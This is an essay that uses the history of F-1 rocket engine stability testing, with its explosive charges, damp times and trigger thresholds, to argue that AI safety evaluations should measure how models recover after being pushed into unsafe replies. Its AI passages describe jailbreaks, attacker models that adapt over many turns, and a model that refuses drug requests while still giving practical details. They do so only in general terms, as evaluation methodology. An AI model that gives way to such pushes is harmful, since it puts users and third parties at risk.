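# Testing whether AI models recover from adversarial pushes: lessons from rocket engine stability rating

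## Combustion instability in engines and safety testing of language models

In stability rating, engineers disturb a rocket engine on purpose while it runs, often by setting off a small explosive charge inside it, and measure whether and how fast the engine settles. NASA did this on 1 December 2011 with the J-2X, a hydrogen-burning engine for the upper stage of a large launcher. Solar Daily's *First J-2X Combustion Stability Test a Success* (2011) describes an 80-second firing with a controlled explosion in the combustion chamber. Three weeks earlier the same engine had run without trouble for 500 seconds, the full length of a mission, so the engineers already knew that it could run. According to NASA's *Welcome to the J-2X Doghouse*, a blog post from shortly before the test, they wanted to use the charge to knock the engine away from its resting state and time its return.

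Developers of AI language models mostly test for safety differently, by running the model on prompts that ask for something harmful and counting the acceptable replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports pre-release tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives a "harmless response rate" of 94.67%, the share of test prompts for which the reply did not help with the requested harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure measures what the model does after a bad reply.

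If developers also deliberately pushed a model off its safe behaviour and measured whether and how fast it came back, would they learn something about its safety that these counts miss? The argument from engines to models is an analogy with no shared physics behind it, so engine data can suggest a test for models but cannot show how models behave.

### How sound and burning drive each other

A liquid-fuel rocket engine burns a fuel with an oxidiser. Both enter the combustion chamber through the injector, a metal plate at the head of the chamber with many small holes. The jets break up into droplets, which evaporate, mix and burn, and the hot gas leaves through the nozzle at the other end. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, give figures for the F-1, the kerosene-and-oxygen engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket.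 Its injector face was a metre across, and about two and a half tonnes of propellant went through it every second. The average chamber pressure was 7,757 kilopascals, about 77 times atmospheric pressure at sea level.

No engine burns perfectly evenly. The flame makes noise, and the noise travels through the chamber as pressure waves. A wave that crosses the spray changes how fast the droplets evaporate and how well the vapour mixes, so the burning speeds up or slows down for a moment. That changes the release of heat, which changes the pressure, which is to say the wave. Whether the wave gains energy from this exchange depends on timing. Lord Rayleigh worked out the condition in 1878. Write p′ for the amount by which the pressure at some point exceeds its average, and q′ for the amount by which the rate of heat release exceeds its own average. Over one cycle of the wave, the burning feeds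 energy into it if

∫ p′ q′ dt > 0

The wave gains energy if the extra heat tends to arrive while the pressure is high, just as a child on a swing goes higher if a parent pushes at the right moment. The wave also constantly loses energy through the nozzle and to friction, so it grows only if it gains energy faster than it loses it.

Pressure oscillations start easily in rocket chambers. According to Yang, Yoon and Wicker (1993), in *Acoustic Waves in Baffled Liquid-Propellant Rocket Engines*, the chamber is almost closed, so it can ring at many frequencies, and little inside it absorbs the sound. Typically, less than 0.1% of the heat of combustion is enough to start and sustain a severe oscillation. Engineers call this combustion instability. Some kinds do little harm, such as "buzz", which rarely exceeds 5% of the average chamber pressure. The high-frequency kind destroys engines because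 the violent motion of the gas drives heat into the chamber walls and the injector face. Yang and colleagues report that the flame can burn through the metal in a few seconds or less. An instability that starts without a deliberate disturbance is called spontaneous, or "self-triggered" in reports on the F-1.

The size of the disturbance matters too. A real chamber can damp its everyday noise but sustain a large oscillation indefinitely, because the response of the burning changes with the strength of the wave. The simplest theory leaves this out. It assumes that a wave grows or shrinks at a fixed rate whatever its size, so an engine that damps a small disturbance would also damp a large one. The size of disturbance above which oscillations grow instead of dying out is called the trigger threshold. Engineers cannot locate this threshold directly if the engine never meets a large disturbance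 in testing, which is why they use an explosive charge.

A combustion chamber, like a guitar string, has natural patterns of vibration, called acoustic modes, each with its own frequency. In longitudinal modes the gas moves back and forth between injector and nozzle. In radial modes it moves between the centre and the wall, and in tangential modes it moves around the chamber. The first tangential mode, the simplest of the tangential ones, caused the trouble in the F-1. In this mode the gas sloshes from one side of the chamber to the other, so the pressure is highest at one side when it is lowest at the opposite side, and it hardly changes along a line across the middle. If that line stays still, the mode is called a standing mode. If the line rotates, the pressure peak travels around the wall, and the mode is called a spinning mode. Spinning modes tend to do more damage because they stir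 the gas against the wall more effectively. In the F-1 the first tangential mode ran at around 500 cycles per second, so each cycle took about two thousandths of a second.

Baffles, the classic remedy, are flat plates that stick out from the injector face into the chamber in a pattern of spokes and rings, dividing the region where burning begins into compartments. Engine builders have used them widely since 1954. Yang and colleagues list the proposed explanations for why they work. The plates may change the shape and frequency of the waves, shield the most sensitive part of the flame from sideways gas motion, or drain energy from the waves as gas swirls off their edges. More than one of these effects can operate at once, and in 1993 nobody could compute from theory which baffle would make a given engine stable. Small changes could matter. In one series of tests on a hydrogen engine, a two-inch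 baffle stopped working after the flame had eroded it to 1.6 inches. Yang and colleagues write that spinning modes are practically unheard of in chambers with baffles, yet Oefelein and Yang, from the same university in the same year, report spinning oscillations in an F-1 injector with baffles. Those baffles were under eight centimetres long in a chamber a metre wide, which left most of the gas free to spin, though that may not be the whole explanation.

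### What a pass rate measures

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, and on its context, all the text it has as input at that moment. The context usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The rest is the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. A turn is one message from one side.

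A conversation with a language model also contains a feedback loop. If the model gives a harmful answer in its third reply, that answer becomes part of the input to its fourth. Experiments are needed to determine whether this loop amplifies bad behaviour, as a combustion chamber can amplify sound, or damps it.

In safety training, developers reward a model for declining or redirecting harmful requests. A reply that declines is called a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a jailbreak as an adversarial prompt meant to get around that training and draw out harmful help. The prompt might put the request inside a story or split it into parts that look innocent. The pass rate is the share of test prompts on which a model behaves acceptably. The harmless response rate and the refusal rate above are both pass rates.

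Researchers have put a lot of work into making these tests harder. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) traces about three years of this work, from handwritten jailbreaks to programs that search for effective ones. It also covers standard collections of harmful requests and platforms that combine fixed prompts with live attacks. Anthropic ran its single-turn prompts in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy. It also ran a matching set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

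A fixed set of attacks is known to be an imperfect measure of a model's resistance. OpenAI built one such set by having attacker models write prompts to break its earlier models, and it cautions that those models' low scores are therefore expected. It took half the prompts from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, to test whether Astra's resistance extended beyond the attacks it had trained on.

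Some tests run over many turns. In Anthropic's, a second Claude model plays the user, following a persona and tactics that policy experts wrote, and tries to steer the conversation gradually toward something harmful. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. OpenAI uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes a test of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If attempts were independent, a model that held out in 99% of them would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time.

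People who call a model safe usually mean that it has a safe disposition, a stable tendency to behave safely across situations, including ones nobody has tried. A glass is fragile even when it sits untouched on a shelf, but we learn how fragile by knocking it. A pass rate is evidence about a model's disposition, but it comes from particular prompts in a particular context, and the context can matter a good deal. The same Fable 5.1 weights scored 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer service, a drop in failures from about one in 19 to about one in 213. Each figure describes the model in a certain setting, so neither is its "real" pass rate.

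### Resistance, recovery and damage in between

"Stable" and "robust" can each mean several things, and both engineers and AI researchers shift between these meanings. Resistance is how hard a system is to disturb. Recovery is whether, and how fast, it returns to normal after a disturbance. Damage in between is the harm that happens while it is away from normal. Rocket engineers call recovery from a large disturbance dynamic stability and measure its speed by damp time, the time the pressure oscillation takes to fall back to an accepted level.

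NASA explains the idea with a ball resting in a valley between two hills. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a hard enough push sends it over a hill and it never returns. Watching the ball at rest doesn't reveal whether the valley is deep or shallow. The analogy describes recovery well but leaves out damage, because nothing in the valley breaks while the ball rolls around.

Engine data show that the three properties do not always change together. Oefelein and Yang compare two early F-1 injectors of nearly the same design, one with a flat face and one with baffles. When the flat-faced injector went unstable, its pressure oscillations typically reached about 150% of the average chamber pressure. With baffles the figure was about 65%, low enough to make serious damage to the engine less likely. But the injector with baffles went into spontaneous instability more often. With either injector,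 an oscillation that had taken hold continued until the propellant stopped flowing. On this evidence, the baffles reduced the damage, came with lower resistance and did not help recovery, so it would be hard to rank the two injectors by a single number for stability.

A similar separation is conceivable in a language model. A push is any disturbance that a tester applies to a model. It can come through the conversation, through the model's surroundings, such as the files and tools it works with, or through direct changes to its weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Two models might each give way to 5% of pushes but differ in what happens next. After a lapse, one returns to its usual behaviour by the next turn, while the other goes on helping with whatever the user asks for the rest of the conversation. Their pass rates on single prompts would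 be identical. A test that requires good behaviour throughout a conversation would not distinguish them either, because a single lapse fails the whole conversation.

Pass rates mainly measure resistance and record little about damage. Fable 5.1 scored slightly below Anthropic's previous release, and much of the gap came from replies about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic says that it deliberately grades strictly and that many of these replies discouraged drug use. Each such reply counts the same as full cooperation in the final percentage.

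A good reason to care about resistance first is that recovery can come too late. If a model gives a user working instructions for a weapon, returning to perfect behaviour one turn later doesn't undo the harm. Recovery matters more where harm builds up over time, as when an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) has started to act badly but could still stop.

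## How the F-1 engine was made to recover from explosions

When Rocketdyne started work on the F-1, which needed 1.5 million pounds of thrust, the biggest rocket engine in production had a thrust of 150,000 pounds. Biggs (2023) recalls in *F-1 Saturn V First Stage Engine* that Rocketdyne's engineers were expecting trouble from a chamber of that size a couple of years before they ran the first engine.

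Oefelein and Yang report that between January 1959 and May 1960, Rocketdyne fired full-size injectors 44 times in cheap, heavy test hardware at a thrust of 1 million pounds. In 20 of those tests, a violent oscillation started spontaneously, with an amplitude well over 100% of the average chamber pressure, and burned the injector face. In Biggs's less alarming account, which seems to describe the same campaign, the first few tests showed some instability that nobody properly understood, the later demonstration tests were all stable, and the company concluded that the design was probably sound. But the test stand ran out of propellant after about half a second at full flow, so, as Biggs points out, the tests could catch an injector that always went unstable but not one that did so occasionally.

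In its first year of testing, at reduced thrust, the complete F-1 engine spontaneously became unstable seven times, in about 10% of tests. Sensors on the chamber detected the shaking and an automatic device shut the engine down before it was damaged, so the engineers treated these events mainly as a nuisance. Then they raised the thrust. McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, dates the first full-length run at rated thrust to 26 May 1962 and the first disaster to 28 June, when an oscillation tore both fuel lines off the engine, which kept running on oxygen alone and burned up. Biggs counts eleven spontaneous instabilities in this period, all of which did damage and three of which destroyed the engine.

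Rocketdyne ran Project First from October 1962 to September 1966, using about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development. Rocketdyne's *History*, a series of quarterly reports on the project, gives the project's aims as building a dynamically stable F-1 on schedule and finding out which features make an engine dynamically stable. The engineers tried 14 injector patterns and 15 baffle layouts, but over 90% of the tests used one family of patterns, 5U, with a baffle that divided the injector face into 13 compartments.

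### Many theories and one test

The committee in charge spent its first months collecting explanations for the instability. It listed 18 possible sources, from the stiffness of the nozzle to the spacing of the injector holes, and heard conflicting theories. One Rocketdyne group argued that an engine would be more stable if its propellants burned closer to the injector face. Richard Priem, a visiting NASA researcher, thought that all rocket engines were essentially unstable. When the committee proposed spreading the burning out along the chamber, Priem told them, "Stability and performance are incompatible," and objected that the change would make the engine less efficient.

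The engineers had no theory good enough to pick an injector, so they had to build candidates and disturb them with explosive charges. In late 1962 they were using charges of 50 grains, about 3 grams. They settled on 13.5 grains of explosive powder, less than a gram, in a 15-centimetre case that stuck out from the side of the chamber. The charge usually went off within a second of the engine reaching full flow. It produced an initial pressure disturbance about equal to the average chamber pressure, and the engineers read the damp time from the pressure record.

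Project First began with three baseline injectors. Two were the flat-faced and baffled 5U injectors compared earlier, and the third was the double-row cluster, a baffled design with paired rows of holes. Spontaneous oscillations in the double-row cluster reached about 400% of the average chamber pressure, far worse than in the other two. Oefelein and Yang list 61 stability rating tests of the three injectors, and the pressure did not settle in any of those tests while the propellant was flowing.

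### Fewer instabilities, but no recovery

The engineers first suspected the plumbing, because propellant jets can pulse as they leave the injector holes, and pressure waves travelling back into the supply passages can make the pulsing worse. Rocketdyne therefore put dams in the ring-shaped channels that feed the holes, added flow diverters behind the injector and inserts in the fuel ports, and later fitted flame arresters to stop the flame from flashing back into the fuel channels.

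These parts made spontaneous instability much rarer in flat-faced injectors and somewhat rarer in baffled ones. By June 1963, neither type had gone unstable spontaneously with a full set of them. But Oefelein and Yang report that none of the parts produced any tendency to recover from the charge. Rocketdyne had removed some causes of oscillations, but once one started, the burning still kept it going.

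The engineers later removed all of these parts, once they had injectors that recovered well and had redesigned the dome that distributes the oxygen.

The engine first showed signs of recovery when engineers widened the injector's fuel holes. The same amount of fuel flows more slowly through a wider hole and breaks into larger drops, which take longer to evaporate. More of the burning then happens further down the chamber, where sideways pressure waves are weaker than at the injector face. The Rocketdyne group had recommended roughly the opposite. The baffled baseline injector began to recover with fuel holes of 7.14 millimetres instead of 4.04, with damp times of 420 ± 368 milliseconds. With holes of 8.89 millimetres, damp times were 200 ± 150 milliseconds.

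Damp times also varied widely in another baffled injector, unit X007. The engineers chose holes of 5.79 millimetres and measured an average damp time of 183 milliseconds, with a range from 10 to 530, or five to 265 cycles at about 500 cycles per second. The injector, setting and charge size were the same throughout, so they could have learned very little from a single test.

Rocketdyne chose the X007 design in June 1963 for the preliminary flight rating tests, an early stage of approval for flight. The preliminary injector ran for a total of 11,040 seconds without spontaneous instability, about 67 times the 165 seconds for which an F-1 burned on a crewed flight. But it did not consistently damp the pressure oscillations set off by the explosive charge. Oefelein and Yang give an average damp time of 108 milliseconds over five rating tests, which presumably leaves out any test in which the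 pressure never settled.

This is the F-1's most important result for how to test a system. Anyone who judged the preliminary injector by its running record would have called the problem solved. Biggs remembers the same pattern from the third year of testing, when the engine no longer became unstable on its own but nine tests with an explosive charge still ended in instability.

### Aiming the sprays

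In the 5U pattern, jets of fuel collide in pairs and spread into a fan of spray. The oxygen jets do the same in groups of two or three. Rocketdyne reduced the angle of each fuel jet from 20 degrees to 15, so that the fuel jets met further from the injector face than the oxygen jets did. Damp times in unit 083, which had this change, averaged 27 milliseconds and ranged from 7 to 50.

The improvement from 183 milliseconds to 27 can't be credited to the angle alone, because the fuel also moved more slowly in unit 083 than in X007, at about 17 metres per second instead of 23. Tests at 46 metres per second show more clearly that the angle mattered. This kind of injector had shown no tendency to recover at that speed, but with the new angle it recovered in 149 milliseconds on average. The angle's share of the improvement is still hard to separate out. Nine further tests of unit 083 averaged 40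 milliseconds, so the earlier result of 27 was slightly lucky.

Rocketdyne made the next big improvement by tilting the oxygen sprays nearest the baffles away from the baffle plates that run outward from the centre of the injector like spokes. In four series of tests on two injectors, damp times fell from about 60 milliseconds to under 13. Oefelein and Yang call this change the factor most responsible for the excellent stability of later injectors.

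Individual tests gave less consistent results. The volume of Rocketdyne's *History* covering October to December 1964 reports that engineers compared three arrangements of the sprays near the baffles of one injector and found no clear advantage for any of them. In another injector with tilted sprays, the disturbances from two charges each damped within one cycle, and the engineers took this as renewed evidence that the sprays near the baffles mattered.

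The reported damp times also depend on what one counts. For an injector with sprays that were both tilted and uneven, Rocketdyne lists six tests, four with damp times under 13 milliseconds and two with times of 41 and 52. The average would be 15.5 milliseconds even if the four fast ones had taken no time. Oefelein and Yang give 14 for what appears to be the same series. They say they neglected the effects of repeated pressure surges in this comparison, which may explain the difference.

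### Resurging and buzz

Those repeated surges, called resurging, were an unwelcome result of the wider fuel holes. After a charge went off, the 500-cycle wave would die down, often completely. Then the pressure would jump again and start another wave without another charge. The surges came irregularly, mostly at 100 to 140 per second, and sometimes stopped on their own. Oefelein and Yang report resurging in every bomb test of a system with enlarged fuel holes, and think it explains why the damp times were so erratic. If the engineers had stopped timing when the wave first died down, they would have recorded many fast recoveries that did not last.

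In late 1962 the committee examined pressure records from the F-1 and a smaller engine and guessed that the surges came from "globs" of unburned propellant exploding in odd places downstream of the injector. Two years later Rocketdyne was also pursuing a different idea, that the oxygen supply was feeding the surges. Its mathematical model predicted that the injector would become stable if the pressure drop on the oxygen side rose to 380 pounds per square inch. The engineers got one injector to 350, and the resurging continued. That counts against the model, although the pressure drop never reached 380.

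The evidence better supported the guess about unburned propellant. Rocketdyne sprayed a film of fuel along the chamber wall to cool it. The pressure wave from the charge seems to have torn pockets of fuel off this film and thrown them into the flame, where they burned suddenly and caused the next surge. When the engineers cut the film from 10.9% of the fuel to 4.6%, resurging became much less common.

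By then the engineers had another problem, called buzz. In the F-1 this was a steady oscillation at about 500 cycles per second that usually started spontaneously. It first appeared when they increased the sideways speed of the oxygen sprays, and in a chamber with poor damping it could set off the destructive kind of wave. To suppress it, Rocketdyne fitted 270 small splitters in the oxygen passages and 40 dams in the baffles, which helped a little. Longer baffles made hardly any difference, and buzz remained a problem into the last stage of development.

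An engine could buzz and still recover well. Between October and December 1964, Rocketdyne deliberately provoked buzz in a small test chamber shaped like a slice of the F-1. The chamber buzzed throughout its half-second at full flow, yet the extra disturbance from an explosive charge died out within 7 milliseconds. By contrast, unit X021, a full-size injector with holes drilled through the bases of its baffles, buzzed much less than usual for its spray pattern in its first two tests. In the third test, engineers set off a charge and the oscillation did not damp. Rocketdyne concluded that the holes might make the engine quieter but did not ensure that it would damp a strong 500-cycle wave.

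### What the baffles did and did not do

Popular accounts tend to credit the baffles. NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America’s First Trips to the Moon* describes them as dividers that engineers added to stabilise the F-1 and solve the problem. The tests partly support this. No flat-faced injector, meaning one without baffles, ever recovered from a charge, even when engineers tried wider fuel holes, the narrower fuel angle, a sloping ring around the edge of the injector and a wider gap at the chamber wall. Tests on the H-1, a smaller Rocketdyne engine, gave the same result.

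But the baffled baseline injector didn't recover in 39 rating tests either. It recovered only after the engineers changed its sprays. In these designs, baffles were necessary for recovery but not enough. Rocketdyne tested baffle layouts with 4 to 53 compartments and found no consistent link between the number of compartments and the damping. Having very few baffles was a risk, though. An injector with only three baffles produced strong 500-cycle oscillations in all three of its tests, and the last test destroyed the injector and severely damaged the test stand.

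The F-1 tests narrowed the possible explanations of how baffles work but did not settle the question. According to Oefelein and Yang, most of the burning in the later injectors took place beyond the tips of the baffles, so the plates can't have worked mainly by enclosing the flame.

### The price of recovery

Priem's warning about performance was partly right. Specific impulse, expressed in seconds, measures an engine's efficiency as the thrust it produces for each unit of propellant it burns per second. The F-1 needed 260 seconds. The flat-faced baseline injector reached 261 but never recovered from an explosive charge. The baffled injector reached only 252 because it used some of its fuel to cool the baffles.

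Rocketdyne rejected some of the designs that recovered fastest because they hurt the engine's performance. An injector with a sloping ring around its edge and a simple three-compartment baffle damped the disturbance from the charge in under 20 milliseconds in each of 25 tests, but its specific impulse was only 239 seconds. Widening the gap between the outermost fuel jets and the chamber wall cut the average damp time from 165 milliseconds to 7, but also reduced performance significantly. With faster oxygen jets, the damp time was 14 milliseconds or less in all six tests, but this design also wasted propellant and needed a very large pressure drop across the injector.

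Unit X033 is the best-known injector that failed to recover. Rocketdyne sized the injector's holes to spread the propellants evenly across its face, which raised the specific impulse by about 1.5 seconds over the injector then in flight rating tests. On X033's third test, an explosive charge set off a 500-cycle oscillation with resurging, which lasted until the chamber pressure fell at shutdown. Oefelein and Yang take this as a sign of a trade-off between stability and performance.

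That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. According to Rocketdyne, the sprays next to X033's baffles were not tilted, which could have caused the failure by itself. Thinning the cooling film improved both stability and performance, because it reduced resurging and raised combustion efficiency. Later injectors with a carefully graded spread of propellants gained performance without losing the ability to recover. Many quick ways to improve recovery did waste propellant, but the engineers eventually found others that didn't, so Priem's word "incompatible" was too strong.

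The table lists the main injectors over the course of the project. The figures are from Oefelein and Yang, except for X033's gain in specific impulse, which is from Rocketdyne, and the final injector's lack of spontaneous instability, which is from Biggs. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Injector | Main feature | Spontaneous instability | Damp time after a charge | Specific impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
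| Flat-faced baseline | No baffles | Yes | Never settled (15 tests) | 261 s |
| Baffled baseline | 13 compartments | Yes, more often | Never settled (39 tests) | 252 s |
| Double-row cluster | Paired rows of holes | Yes | Never settled (7 tests) | – |
| Baffled baseline, modified | Fuel holes of 7.14 mm, then 8.89 mm | – | 420 ± 368 ms, then 200 ± 150 ms | – |
| X007 | Fuel holes of 5.79 mm | – | Average 183 ms, range 10–530 | – |
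| Preliminary flight rating | Same design as X007 | None in 11,040 s | Average 108 ms (5 tests), but did not settle consistently | 256.5 s |
| 083 | Narrower fuel angle | – | Average 27 ms, range 7–50 | – |
| 056 and 092 | Tilted sprays near baffles | – | About 60 ms before tilting, under 13 ms after | – |
| Flight rating | Tilted sprays, thinner cooling film | None in 38,798 s | Average 46 ms (7 tests) | 264.5 s |
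| X033 | Even spread of propellants | – | Did not settle on third test | About 1.5 s above flight rating |
| Final flight injector | Graded spread of propellants | None | Consistently within the 45 ms limit | 265.4 s |

### From 100 milliseconds to 45

The flight rating injector combined the narrower fuel angle, the tilted sprays and the thinner cooling film. In late 1964 it had to damp the oscillations from an explosive charge within 100 milliseconds, and it did so three times in a complete engine. But when the injector was tested in a thrust chamber without the rest of the engine in October and November, damp times after 14 charges ranged from 8 milliseconds to more than 400, and four were over the limit.

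In each of those four slow tests, Rocketdyne found damage to the injector and its rubber seals. It isn't clear whether leaking propellant kept the oscillation going or a long oscillation caused the leaks. The same doubt applies to injector 084. It recovered from four charges in an average of 34 milliseconds, which looked like a significant improvement, but it failed to recover from the fifth. Its seals had failed too, and the engineers called the series inconclusive.

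In two engine tests from the same months, the pressure "popped", meaning that it jumped although no explosive charge had been set off, probably because of leaks in the injector. The disturbances died out after 25 and 35 milliseconds. These recoveries are useful evidence because nobody had designed the disturbances, but two cases can't show how the engine would have handled larger ones.

The final flight injector had to recover within 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles of the 500-cycle-per-second wave. The flight rating injector averaged 46 milliseconds, so it would have exceeded that limit about half the time. Rocketdyne enlarged the oxygen passages, tapered the fuel ports and varied the hole sizes across the injector face to improve the mixture. By November 1965 it had completed the stability demonstrations for crewed flight.

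The engineers also checked whether the final injector recovered away from its normal settings. They varied the thrust from about 79% to 119% of the rated value and tried ratios of oxygen to fuel on either side of the design value of 2.4. Oefelein and Yang plot damp times from 20 tests against chamber pressure and from 14 tests against the mixture ratio. The pressure settled fastest at the rated settings, where Rocketdyne had done most of its tuning. Weak resurging became less common at higher thrust and more common at lower thrust. A damp time measured at rated thrust therefore could not represent the whole operating envelope, the range of conditions for which the engineers wanted to claim stability. Thirty-four tests are also few for mapping that range, given how much damp times had varied at a single setting in earlier injectors.

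All 65 F-1 engines that flew on the 13 Saturn V launches worked successfully. Biggs reports no further instability after the final design passed its tests. This record is consistent with an engine that can recover from large disturbances, but it doesn't prove that the F-1 could, because the engines may never have met one in flight.

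## Why long runs without trouble do not show stability

The preliminary F-1 injector ran for 11,040 seconds without going unstable on its own, yet it did not reliably settle after an explosive charge. An engine can damp every disturbance it meets in ordinary running and still go unstable after a slightly larger one. Even for ordinary running, a few thousand seconds without trouble is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

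### How one engine can be both stable and unstable

Crocco and Cheng described the possibility of an engine having a trigger threshold in *Theory of Combustion Instability in Liquid Propellant Rocket Motors* in the 1950s, before anyone had fired an F-1.

They thought this was partly because some of the processes in burning speed up exponentially with temperature. Suppose a reaction doubles its speed with every extra 100 degrees. If the temperature swings 100 degrees either way, the speed ranges from half to twice its usual value, and the average of those two extremes is 1.25 times the usual speed. With a swing of 200 degrees, the speed ranges from a quarter to four times its usual value, and the average is about 2.1 times. Doubling the swing more than quadruples the increase in average speed. Strong pressure waves can also steepen into shock waves, which may speed up the reactions further.

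A short equation can produce such a threshold. Let A be the size of the pressure oscillation and t the time:

dA/dt = −aA + bA³ − cA⁵

The constants a, b and c are all positive, and b² is greater than 4ac. The first term is the damping of a small wave minus the energy that the burning feeds into it. The second is the extra energy that the burning supplies once the wave is strong, and the third represents whatever eventually stops the growth. The equation is a sketch of the behaviour, not a model of any real engine. It extends the Stuart–Landau equation, which, according to *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021), can describe how an oscillation's size changes near the conditions where it first appears.

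Dividing by A gives the wave's growth rate, −a + bA² − cA⁴. For a very small wave this is just −a, so the wave shrinks. The growth rate is zero at two other sizes:

A² = (b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2c

The smaller of the two amplitudes is the trigger threshold. A wave just below it dies out, and a wave just above it grows. The larger is the amplitude of the steady, violent oscillation that the growing wave reaches.

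With a = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is at A = 1 and the violent oscillation is at A = 2. The table gives the time a disturbance takes to fall to A = 0.1. The last column gives the time an engineer would predict from the damping of small waves alone.

| Initial size of disturbance | Time to settle | Prediction from small waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 1.21 | 0.57 |
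| 1.01 | Never settles | 0.58 |

The prediction is decent at half the threshold and useless just above it.

If the damping constant a falls below zero, even the smallest wave grows and the engine is spontaneously unstable. If a rises above b²/4c, which is 6.25 here, the threshold disappears and the engine recovers from any disturbance. Between those values, the engine can run quietly or violently at the same setting. *Rijke tube* (2022), a review of research on a simple heated tube that can sound a loud note, calls this range by its standard name, the bistable region. An engine in this region also shows hysteresis, which *Mean-field synchronization model of turbulent thermoacoustic transitions* (2022) links to this abrupt kind of onset. In the example, once the violent oscillation has started, the engineers would have to raise a past 6.25 to stop it, not just back above zero.

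In the F-1 tests, the dams and flow diverters that made spontaneous instability rare may have raised *a* from below zero into the bistable region, but not beyond it. Oefelein and Yang don't describe the tests this way, and an equation for a single amplitude leaves out some of the ways that vibration modes in a real chamber can exchange energy.

*Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) gives laboratory evidence that the two states coexist. It describes a turbulent combustor run at one mixture of fuel and air at a time. With the leanest mixtures the pressure fluctuated only slightly, and with the richest it oscillated strongly. In between, disturbances from turbulence switched the combustor back and forth between the two states without any change in the mixture. But some combustors have no trigger threshold. Their oscillation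 grows gradually as the setting changes, so a test with small disturbances would be a fair guide to the effect of large ones.

### Estimating damping from ordinary noise

Engineers can also measure damping without a charge. Turbulence constantly disturbs the gas in the chamber and makes it ring faintly. This ringing produces a peak in the spectrum of the pressure record at the frequency of the mode, and the faster the engine damps the ringing, the broader the peak. In the equation above, the width of the peak at half its maximum power is a/π cycles per second, with a measured per second, so an engineer can calculate a from an ordinary run.

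The method harms nothing, uses every second of running, and can show that a is drifting towards zero. It is also better than judging an engine by how rough it sounds. Crocco and Cheng pointed out that a very rough engine can be stable and a fairly smooth one unstable, and recommended looking instead for regular oscillations, or for pressures at different points in the chamber that rise and fall together.

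But we can learn very little about b from a small wave, and the trigger threshold depends on b. Compare the engine in the example with another that has the same a and c but b = 3. In this second engine, b² (9) is less than 4ac (16), so it has no threshold and recovers from any disturbance. Now suppose that noise keeps A at about 0.05 in both. The waves then shrink at a rate of 3.9875 in the engine with a threshold and 3.9925 in the engine without one. That difference, about an eighth of one per cent, would be very hard to detect in a pressure record from a rocket engine. A charge that pushed A to 1.5 would distinguish the engines immediately, because the waves would grow in the first and shrink in the second.

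Louder noise would help, because larger waves carry more information about b. In some turbulent combustors, bursts of regular oscillation interrupt the ordinary noise, and an engineer would notice them just by listening. Listening doesn't help when an engine's noise stays well below the threshold. In the usual theory of noise-driven jumps, the chance of a jump falls exponentially as the noise weakens. If the relevant factor is one in a thousand, halving the intensity of the noise makes it one in a million. Such an engine could run quietly for a very long time and still be destroyed by a single hard knock.

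The same problem could arise with a language model. A developer could search ordinary conversations for small lapses and measure how quickly they fade. This would take little effort and be worth doing, but if models have anything like a trigger threshold, fast recovery from small lapses would not reveal it. The equation describes gas and flame, so it is not evidence that models have such a threshold.

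### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would be a piece of luck with a chance of less than one in twenty. Statisticians call this figure a 95% upper bound. It is the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, and the true rate may be far lower.

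The same rule works for running time if events occur at a constant rate. After 11,040 seconds without spontaneous instability, the upper bound is 3/11,040, or about one event per 3,700 seconds. The first stage of a Saturn V had five F-1 engines. If each burned for 150 seconds, a flight added up to 750 seconds of running, and the bound is about one event in five flights. The flight rating injector ran for 38,798 seconds without spontaneous instability, which lowers the bound to about one event in 17 flights. To lower it to one in 1,000 by running alone, Rocketdyne would have needed 2.25 million seconds without an event. That is 15,000 full-length firings, compared with about 3,200 full-scale tests of all kinds in the whole F-1 programme.

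The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. In 2001, Flight 142, an Ariane 5 launch, left two satellites in too low an orbit. Arianespace's inquiry found a combustion instability during ignition of the upper-stage engine. If instability arises mainly at ignition, one long firing counts as only a single trial.

If a language model answers all 1,000 test prompts safely, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe answers is 0.3%. Over a million conversations with one comparable request each, that allows up to 3,000 unsafe answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million prompts, all answered safely. A developer can run that many, so the number of trials required is much less of an obstacle for models than it was for Rocketdyne.

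The harder problem is that the rule assumes comparable trials, meaning a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. A thousand rewordings of one request give much less evidence than a thousand independent trials, and attackers look for the requests that the developer didn't sample. In the amplitude equation, the outcome depends on the size of the disturbance. More trials of the same kind lower the bound on failures under the same kind of disturbance, but they don't show what happens under a larger one.

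### Ariane's second flight

Ariane 1, the first launcher in the European series, had four Viking engines in its first stage. The European Space Agency lists its first launch on 24 December 1979 and a failed second launch, L02, on 23 May 1980. *Firewheel (Feuerrad)*, a page from MPE, the German research institute that lost a satellite on L02, attributes the loss to combustion instability in one of the Vikings, which caused an explosion shortly after launch. The next Ariane flew almost 13 months later.

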